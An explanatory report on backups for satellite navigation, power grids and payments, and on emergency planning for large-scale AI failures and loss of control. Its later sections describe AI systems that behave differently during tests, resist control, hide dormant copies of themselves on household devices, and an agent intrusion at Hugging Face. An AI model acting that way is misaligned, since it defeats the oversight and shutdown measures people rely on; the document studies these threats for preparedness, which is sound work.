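*The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) estimates that losing all satellite navigation would cost the UK £1.4 billion if the outage lasted 24 hours and £7.6 billion if it lasted seven days. Flytkjær and Sabri, of the consultancy London Economics, assessed each use in the economy separately and interviewed more than 20 experts. They also estimated the yearly benefit of having the signal.

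| Use | Benefit per year (£ million) | Loss in a seven-day outage (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | 5,805 | 3,534 |
| Roads | 5,674 | 1,660 |
| Shipping and ports | 568 | 1,500 |
| Surveying | 128 | 527 |
| Farming | 524 | 224 |
| Rail | 20 | 140 |
| Finance | 2 | None |
| All uses, including others | 13,622 | 7,644 |

When satellite signals fail, finance loses nothing because traders and exchanges already own good clocks. Aircraft lose very little because they carry other navigation equipment. Ports are badly exposed because automatic cranes stop working and have no alternative.

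A week's share of the yearly benefit of satellite navigation is about £262 million, but losing the signal for a week costs 29 times as much. Flytkjær and Sabri calculated the benefit by comparing today's Britain with one that had never adopted satellite navigation and would have used something else. They calculated the loss by comparing it with a Britain that has adopted the signal and suddenly has to manage without it. Systems for tracking emergency vehicles and crews, for example, bring a benefit of only £110 million a year, yet a seven-day outage of those systems costs almost £2 billion. The ratio of 29 is rough because some uses are counted in only one of the two totals. Without port operations, which are counted only as a loss, it would be about 24.

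The totals also rest on untested assumptions. The study assumed that services which an earlier edition had judged able to survive five days, including mobile networks, could survive seven, but a clock in holdover may stay accurate enough for five days and fail on the sixth. The study also did not estimate losses in the energy sector.

Smaller outages are more likely. Flytkjær and Sabri considered a jammer at the port of Dover, which handles £334 million of goods a day. In a 24-hour disruption, more than 850 lorries could form a queue over 10 km long. They treat £334 million as the maximum economic loss, though much of that cargo would only be delayed by a day.

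The main American estimate of losses from a GPS outage is in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research institute RTI International. It covers ten industries and draws on about 200 experts (Trajectory Magazine, *A Vulnerable GPS*). The study estimates that a 30-day outage would cause losses of about $1 billion a day, assuming other countries' satellite systems were disrupted too (GPS World, *What value does precise timing hold for GPS*). The losses would be 50% higher in April and May, when farmers use GPS for planting (ExecutiveGov, *Report US Would See 1B in Economic Losses During GPS Outage*, 2019).

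The American daily figure is smaller than the British one, although the US economy is several times larger. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in what the two studies counted. Emergency services account for nearly half of the British loss, but the RTI study could not put a value on the benefits to them, according to Leveson (2019), who reviewed it for a US advisory board. Comparing the two totals is therefore a poor way to judge how much more one country depends on satellites than the other.

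RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* concludes that the daily loss from a GPS outage far outweighs the cost of building backups. That comparison leaves out how likely an outage is and how much of the loss a backup would prevent. Britain has allocated £319 million to two ground-based systems. If they prevented all of the £7.6 billion loss from a seven-day outage, the chance of one such outage during their lifetime would have to be 4.2% for them to break even. If they prevented half, it would have to be 8.3%. Users would also have to buy receivers, which the £319 million may not cover.

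### A signal from the ground

One of the two British systems is *eLoran*, a modern form of the long-range radio navigation that Allied ships and aircraft used in the Second World War. Stations on land send low-frequency pulses at exactly known times, and a ship's receiver measures the differences between their arrival times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If two stations transmit together and one pulse arrives 10 microseconds before the other, the ship is 3 km closer to the first station, so it lies on a particular curve. Another pair of stations gives a second curve, and the ship is where the two cross. A receiver whose position is already known needs only one station to get the time.

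Satellite signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a small jammer can drown them out. eLoran's signals are much stronger, so jamming them over a wide area takes a large transmitter. The British government's *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech* (2026) calls eLoran jamming-proof, but the government also plans to monitor it for interference.

A one-microsecond error in an eLoran station's clock would shift the measured distance by 300 metres. If the stations took their time from GPS, their clocks would eventually drift after GPS failed, making the backup inaccurate too. *Britain Launches Secure Satellite Timing System to Guard Critical Services* (Jenkins, 2026) describes a project called TOUCAN to avoid this. An eLoran station and the National Physical Laboratory, which keeps the UK's official time, will send each other signals through a communications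 satellite. If the station's clock is ahead by x and each signal takes d to arrive, the laboratory measures a delay of d − x and the station measures d + x. Half the difference is x, so engineers can correct the clock without knowing d. A severe solar storm could disrupt both GPS and the satellite link, so the stations also need clocks that can hold time on their own.

The US Coast Guard switched off its Loran transmitters in 2010. Most sailors and pilots had moved to GPS by then, and the government considered Loran outdated and little used. But few people use a backup while the main service works, so the number of users is a poor measure of its value. Many Western countries also closed their systems, while China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia still run theirs, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

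Rebuilding is slow. In 2017 London Economics estimated that three British eLoran masts would cost about £50 million over 15 years, according to *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017) by RNTF, an American foundation that campaigns for GPS backups. The UK published a plan for resilient timing in 2023, but the science minister later admitted that the plan had received no substantial funding. The government's space strategy of September 2026, reprinted in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), lists £71 million for eLoran and £248 million for a National Timing Centre, which will send out time by radio, internet and fibre.

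The timing centre is further along than eLoran. In *Science Minister speech at Royal Institute of Navigation* (2026), the minister, McDonald, expected the centre to have an initial capability in 2027, but said of eLoran only that the government had "engaged industry". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025) had listed targets of a first eLoran service by early 2028 and a full one by 2030, but said these dates were not a firm commitment. McDonald also said the government had run its first national-scale wargame on losing the satellite signal.

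The United States has not chosen a GPS backup system. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for ideas in March 2025, and by April 2026 companies expected it to propose rules soon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NextNav Cleared for More Coexistence Tests* (2026). Much of the argument concerns NextNav, a company that wants to rearrange a radio band so it can run a 5G network that also provides position and time. Railways, toll operators and utilities use the same band and fear interference. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Lawmakers Wary Of NextNav Proposal* (2026) reports that at least eight members of Congress raised that concern at a hearing in June. In *America Has No GPS Backups*, NextNav's chief executive, Sorond, replies that the company's studies show the services can coexist, but the company has a large financial interest in the outcome. In December, a column shared in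 RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) still argued that a domestic backup falls within the Defense Department's mission.

### Restarting a grid without outside power

Most large power stations need electricity for pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, operators therefore need a few stations that can start without outside power, an ability called *black start*. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because a battery or small diesel generator can open their water gates. Operators use such a station to power a line to a larger one, and they connect some customers to give the generators a steady load. This creates a small working grid called an *island*. If operators add too many customers at once, the generators slow down and the island can collapse. Operators build several islands in parallel and join them once their voltages and the timing of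 their alternating current match.

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all demand on their mainland grids, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, in a cascade that took about 90 seconds (Digital Substation). The final investigation, published by a panel of 49 experts in March 2026, attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting in Spain, according to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. As generators disconnected, the voltage rose, which triggered protective disconnections of more generators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes this as the first blackout of its kind in the continental European grid.

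Some of the first attempts at a black start failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly. Three hours after the collapse, Spain had eight islands running and had partly reconnected to the rest of Europe. Power Peak Digest reports that operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 Spanish time, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, about 16 hours after it.

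During the Iberian blackout, most hospital generators in Portugal kept working, but major hospitals were already short of fuel about seven hours before power returned. A second day without power would have been much harder to manage. The panel made 23 recommendations, including some on preparing better to restore the grid, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

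### Paying when the network is down

A card payment normally needs a data connection so that the customer's bank can approve it. Without one, the chip on the card can still check the PIN, and the shop's terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns. The bank cannot check the customer's balance until then, so someone has to accept the risk that the money is not there. If a supermarket chain takes 100,000 offline payments averaging 300 kronor and 1% of them prove worthless, it loses 300,000 kronor, whereas refusing cards would have meant turning away 30 million kronor of sales.

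Swedes use little cash, and until recently they had few ways to pay without a connection. Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* reported that in 2025 offline payment did not work for contactless cards or phone wallets. According to the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden*, the central bank has to make sure that people can pay in a peacetime crisis and when the country is on heightened alert. The Riksbank reached an agreement with banks, shops and other companies in October 2025.

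Since 1 July 2026, people in Sweden have had more options for buying essential goods in shops with a physical card and PIN during a data outage of up to seven days, according to the Riksbank's *Offline payments*. The arrangement does not yet cover phone payments, but the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* says the bank is investigating an offline version of Swish, a popular payment app, with the company and the banks that own it. The parties have agreed to the seven-day target, but only a long outage or a full rehearsal could show whether shops and banks would meet it.

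Offline card payments work without a data connection but not without electricity, because terminals need power. They would have been little use in a Spanish shop with no generator. Cash works without electricity if the shop is willing to open its till and do the sums by hand, but only until people run out of notes, and cash machines may not be able to supply more. A household that spends 400 kronor a day on essentials and keeps 1,000 kronor at home can pay for two and a half days.

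Cash also becomes less useful as fewer people use it, because shops stop accepting it and banks remove cash machines. The Riksbank has therefore asked people to use cash regularly as well as store it. It also wants the government to make shops accept cash for essential goods, according to PaySpace Magazine's *Riksbank prioritises offline payments in contingency planning*.

### Who pays, who tests and how long it lasts

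| Backup | Who pays | Who can test it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local clocks | Each owner | Each owner, by disconnecting the satellite signal | Minutes to years, depending on the clock and the accuracy needed |
| eLoran (planned in the UK) | Taxpayers for the transmitters, users for receivers | The government and users together | As long as stations have power and correct time |
| Black start | Usually electricity customers, through their bills | Grid operators and power stations | Needed only until the grid is back, 12 to 16 hours in Iberia |
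| Offline cards in Sweden | Banks, card companies and shops | The same companies, by cutting the data link | Up to seven days, with power at the till |
| Cash | The central bank, banks, shops and holders | Everyone, by using it | Until people run out of notes |

Cash is the only one of these backups that people test every day, because they use it for ordinary purchases. Black start, which means restarting a grid after a total shutdown, is the hardest to test fully because operators can't cut power to a whole country for a trial. They can start individual stations and rehearse the rest on simulators, but the failed first attempts in Iberia suggest that such tests miss some problems that emerge in a real blackout.

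### Whether AI services now belong in this group

Dependence on AI resembles dependence on satellite timing, electricity and payments in some ways. About three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI in 2024, and on 3 September 2026 three of the best-known AI services failed on the same morning. Flytkjær and Sabri note that many critical sectors depend on satellite signals without knowing it. Firms can also depend on AI unknowingly, when a vendor has built it into another product.

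Having several AI providers may also give less protection than it seems to. A GPS receiver that can use the European, Russian and Chinese systems as well keeps working if one system breaks down, but the extra systems help much less against jamming, because all four send weak signals at similar frequencies. AI providers can share a cloud or a data centre, so one outage could affect several of them.

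The evidence that AI use is essential is much weaker. A bank that uses AI only to summarise meetings counts among the three-quarters that use AI, but could manage without it for months. Reports on the 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 did not describe patients without care or shops unable to take payments. The model was too new for its withdrawal to be a hard test, but most customers could also fall back on an older model, a rival's model or their own staff, whereas a port crane that needs a satellite signal has no similar fallback.

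AI users also pay for the service, so a provider can charge more for reserved capacity. A firm that wants independence can run an open-weight model on its own computers, much as a stock exchange runs its own clocks. AI users can therefore buy for themselves some of the protection that taxpayers have to buy for satellite timing. They may still buy too little of it, for the same reason that phone companies may buy cheap clocks.

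The British figures suggest comparing the loss from a week without a technology with the benefit it provides in a normal week. If everyone could go straight back to the old method, the two would be about equal, a ratio of 1. For satellite navigation the ratio is roughly 29. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI. It is probably low for firms that still have the staff and software they used last year, and it will rise as firms give them up. On present evidence, a national AI backup on the scale of eLoran would be hard to justify, but a survey of hospitals, banks and utilities would cost very little by comparison.

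Repeated surveys could show whether fallbacks for AI are keeping up with dependence on it. Between the 2017 and 2021 British estimates, growing use of satellite navigation added £1,174 million to the estimated cost of an outage, while better clocks and other protections cut it by £1,171 million. Some of that reduction came from drivers who switched to smartphones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi hotspots and phone masts.

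## Emergency plans for large-scale AI failures

Suppose hundreds of hospitals and water companies use the same AI model, and an update makes its advice unreliable. Each organisation has a continuity plan, but it covers only that organisation's own work. They also need a shared emergency plan, agreed before anything goes wrong, that specifies who warns the other users, which customers the provider should cut off first, and who decides that the model is safe to use again.

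### What the plan has to settle

A hospital that finds three wrong doses in its discharge letters cannot know that fifty other hospitals have found similar errors unless they all report them to the same place. Once someone spots the pattern, a person or agency needs the authority to declare an emergency on incomplete evidence, and one body has to take command. A health ministry, a water regulator and a cybersecurity agency could all claim that role, or each could assume that another had taken it.

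Whoever is in command then chooses what to stop and what to keep running. Patients and households need instructions they can act on, such as checking a new prescription with a pharmacist or boiling tap water. The plan also needs conditions for restarting the model. None of the 40 laws, standards and policies that Perez examined fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests a quick way to find gaps in emergency plans. Officials imagine that a failure happened today, then ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need.

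### RAND's report on loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, covers emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences could be catastrophic. It examines detection, escalation and containment, and recommends ways to fill the gaps at each stage.

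Detection relies on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks, and models may behave differently during tests. These methods can fail. In July 2026, a year after the report, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing its source and before OpenAI had traced it, according to Perez.

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track large computing resources. Developers should also prepare fast, flexible containment measures, because ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough and containment may fail if an AI system has already gained control of significant resources.

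These recommendations are expert judgement. They name who should do the work, but leave developers and governments to set the missing threshold.

### Grading the response by severity

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares 12 scenarios by severity and persistence, using economic impact as a rough guide. It divides them into three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

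*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on that work by matching responses to severity. It covers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, the only remedy is prevention, such as giving every large power station a physical off switch that no software can override. In the other incidents, either an AI system deliberately resists control or people lose control by accident, perhaps because many systems react to one another too fast for anyone to intervene.

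| Class | If the AI resists control | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Monitor more closely and isolate particular systems | Use automatic cut-offs and require human approval |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Cut networks and access to computing | Let regulators order shutdowns and split up national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Coordinate shutdowns across countries |

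The measures in the right-hand column mostly work like the *circuit breakers* that halt stock trading when prices plunge. They start automatically at a preset point and are easy to reset. The measures in the middle column need approval from a more senior person at each step, and stay in place until someone has verified that the danger is over.

A government should move up to the next class of measures roughly when the incident's damage matches the damage the measure would do. If closing a country's data centres would cost £10 billion, the government would wait until the incident had done about that much harm. If better backups cut the cost of closing them to £2 billion, it could act once the harm reached about £2 billion. Gruetzemacher therefore counts reserves of food, medicine and power as protection against AI, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown they know people can survive.

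Containment alone doesn't end the emergency, because an AI system that resists control might have hidden dormant copies of itself on household devices that could restart when networks reopen. Responders have to remove the threat before they lift network restrictions. Systems should restart in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them.

The framework doesn't cover detection, which is a serious gap because choosing between the two columns requires knowing whether the AI is resisting. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this gap, and also says that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that international coordination needs much more work. Stock exchanges and nuclear plants have long used circuit breakers, but Gruetzemacher reports no test of the framework on AI.

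### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues argue against planning around a few likely scenarios, because even the most likely one will probably not happen as predicted. The choice of scenarios can also distort a plan. In the 2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government used to plan for national emergencies concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

Their alternative is to look for government capabilities that would help in many different crises. It has four steps:

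1. Collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, the scenarios differ on three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm.
2. List capabilities as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed systems".
3. For each capability in each scenario, ask whether it applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. Then rate its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.
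4. Choose a decision rule and count the scenarios in which each capability meets it. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts those in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects.

With 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, the full exercise has 1,820 combinations. The pilot covered 13 capabilities, or 364 combinations. The research team did the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice.

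Mobilising institutions and working with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But when the team counted only cases in which a capability would change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed systems in 32%. Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely to end one by itself.

The team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities would generally need preparation before a crisis. It treats the ranking as tentative, which is appropriate given the small number of ratings. The method does not set triggers for action or measure which capabilities governments actually have.

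### An unreliable model in hospitals and water companies

None of the three approaches quite fits the failure at the start of this section. If the provider can still switch the model off, the failure isn't a loss of control in RAND's sense. If hospitals could manage without the model, the failure would belong in Gruetzemacher's category for lapses where full control is easy to regain. If they had lost the staff and skills to do so, it would look more like what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", a gradual loss of control through dependence. The four classes in the capability study don't cover the failure either, although a government could add it and rate the same capabilities against it.

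Parts of each approach would still help. The mandatory reporting that Somani and colleagues suggest would bring the hospitals' complaints together. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check their contacts with AI companies, deployers and regulators. This would settle who is in charge at little cost.

Gruetzemacher's comparison of the two kinds of damage helps planners decide what to stop. Suppose 500 hospitals use the model, and each makes two serious errors a day while using it. A hospital that stops using the model makes an average of 0.5 errors a day with a working fallback. Without one, it makes six, because staff fall behind. The table shows the total errors per day.

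| Response | 400 hospitals have a fallback | 200 hospitals have a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model running everywhere | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stop it everywhere | 800 | 1,900 |
| Stop it only where there is a fallback | 400 | 700 |

Stopping the model everywhere reduces harm if most hospitals have a fallback, but nearly doubles it if most do not. In both cases, it is best to stop the model only at hospitals that have a fallback, provided the commander has an up-to-date list of them. Staff at the other hospitals can check the model's riskiest outputs. Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the AI by default if the breaker is compromised, but this could be dangerous for a hospital or water company that has nothing to switch to.

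### Reporting rules and national plans

Three sets of laws deal with the reporting of serious AI incidents:

| Law | Deadline for a report | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2026 |

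Mengesha and colleagues give the EU date, but it may have had little practical effect so far. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main duties for those.

If a model made 1,000 serious errors a day and its provider took 15 days to report the problem, it would have made 15,000 errors by then. In California, the provider might not have to report a model that had only become unreliable, because the state's definition of a critical safety incident centres on stolen models, catastrophic harm, loss of control and models that deceive their developers.

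A report also achieves little if the agency that receives it cannot act. Mengesha and colleagues point out that all three laws assume the recipient can trace a failure, contain it and repair the damage. According to Perez, US state laws on AI require reports and assessments but give nobody the power to halt a running system.

National plans are only beginning to cover AI. China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The UK assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026. But its risk register classifies AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out what capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

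*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) cites a 2023 US federal review that found significant gaps in the country's planning, organisation, equipment, training, exercises, capacity and coordination for national emergencies of all kinds.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes a checklist for judging countries' readiness. The criteria are whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements to work together, whether they have held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and whether anyone reviews incidents afterwards. These are sensible minimum requirements, but a country could meet the one on exercises with a single afternoon's discussion.

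### What the exercises found

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 with different groups. Players acted as the US president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

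The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further action, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed an AI acting alone, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly do both, players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

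All four groups wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they did not know which machines were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines. The groups also wanted a more detailed list of the infrastructure most at risk.

The AI incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could help the two governments avoid a military response to an accident by letting each quickly ask the other whether it was behind an apparent attack. That requires officials on both sides to answer promptly and to have some reason to believe each other, so the channel needs regular tests.

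*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 players acting as cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

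The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks because they had no independent way to evaluate the model. International negotiations were too slow to help. The players found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

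These findings support Somani and colleagues' complaint about missing thresholds and are consistent with the high ranking of coordination in the capability study, but they are weak evidence. About 50 people took part in the American exercises, and only 17 of them were current or former government officials. The exercises showed what people wanted when they had no plan, but did not show that any particular plan works. Both scenarios involved cyberattacks, so neither tested how officials would handle a popular model that had quietly become unreliable.

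### Nuclear accidents and pandemics

The Soviet Union took almost three days to publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and did so only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a convention that requires governments to notify others of accidents that could affect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency also provides a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that standard terms like those in this scale save people from having to agree on meanings during a crisis.

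American nuclear plants have much stricter rules. They sort emergencies into four classes with triggers set in advance. Once signs of an emergency are available, a plant has 15 minutes to declare it and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. Plants also hold a full exercise with those authorities every two years. AI developers could not meet the 15-minute limits for every fault, because a silent error may take days to confirm, but they could commit to warning hospitals and utilities before finishing an investigation.

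Japan took a month to raise the Fukushima accident to the highest level of the international scale for nuclear events. Faster warnings do not guarantee a good response, however. More than 50 patients died during or soon after hurried evacuations from hospitals and care homes near the plant. An emergency plan for AI could cause similar harm if it ordered every hospital to disconnect its AI systems at once.

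Pandemic rules also work better for notification than for action. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The organisation declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments did not take strong measures until March.

Drills help only if someone acts on the results. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic and found that social care would struggle to cope, but it still had not implemented many of the lessons when Covid-19 arrived. The plan also focused too narrowly on influenza, which had topped the national risk register since 2008. Mengesha and colleagues say the preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease.

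Mengesha notes that nuclear and health authorities built trust over decades, while AI planners may not have that long. He also notes that AI harms are harder to categorize. He proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified scenarios and what resources they would commit. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if they broke their commitments. A public authority would look for conflicts, such as two utilities that both expect to use the same emergency team. The proposal is untested, and companies may resist it because it would limit their freedom to decide later.

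### Detailed plans or general resilience

Supporters of detailed plans for extreme scenarios argue that governments cannot improvise a response to them. Ordinary continuity planning does not cover an AI system that hides copies of itself, or specify who may cut off a country's networks. In the capability study, some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, so a single gap could make the whole response fail.

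Others put more weight on general resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life and argues that resilience should be central to national AI strategy. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, considers the scenarios so uncertain that governments should focus on keeping policymakers informed and responding quickly.

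A survey of experts gives this side some support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other specialists. It ranked sharing information about incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The survey was about security rather than emergencies in general, and four of the researchers disclosed that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

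Whether a detailed plan for an extreme AI disaster is a better investment than general measures depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose it would cost £10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, while ordinary AI failures cost £500 million a year. A detailed plan that halves the damage from the disaster saves an average of £50 million a year, while general measures that cut all losses by 5% save £30 million. If the chance of disaster is only 0.1%, the detailed plan saves £5 million and the general measures save about £25 million. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to show which investment is better.

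Governments can start with measures that help in both existential and less severe failures, such as naming a lead institution, listing critical users and their fallbacks, and rehearsing a selective shutdown. The worst cases may require fairly few additional capabilities. In the pilot study, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios all involved containing AI models, the computing they run on, deployed systems or infrastructure. Some would still be hard for governments to prepare because they require the authority to shut down things that millions of people use.

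### Whether fallbacks encourage risk-taking

Good fallbacks might encourage organisations to take more risks. A hospital that knows it can switch to an older model may adopt a new one sooner, and a provider may test its updates less carefully if customers can easily recover from mistakes. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety equipment in cars had led people to drive more dangerously, although later research found that seat belts still saved lives overall.

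If a fallback reduces the harm from each failure by 60%, total harm increases only if failures become more than two and a half times as frequent. That could happen if organisations started using AI in many more places. It is more likely if the fallback protects the organisation adopting AI better than it protects the public, for example if it keeps a hospital's billing running but not its emergency department.

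Going without fallbacks is a poor way to make companies careful, because patients would bear much of the harm and providers would be slower to stop a dangerous model. Mengesha argues that planning for failure does not weaken the case for prevention, which he says still has the highest expected value against existential risks. He supports planning for failure as well because even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail.

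Regulators could limit the moral hazard by tying how much an organization may use AI to the capacity of its fallback. Before doubling the number of patients its AI system handles, a hospital would have to show in a drill that its staff or another system could take over the urgent cases. An AI provider would still have to pass the same safety tests before each release, however well its customers could cope without the model.
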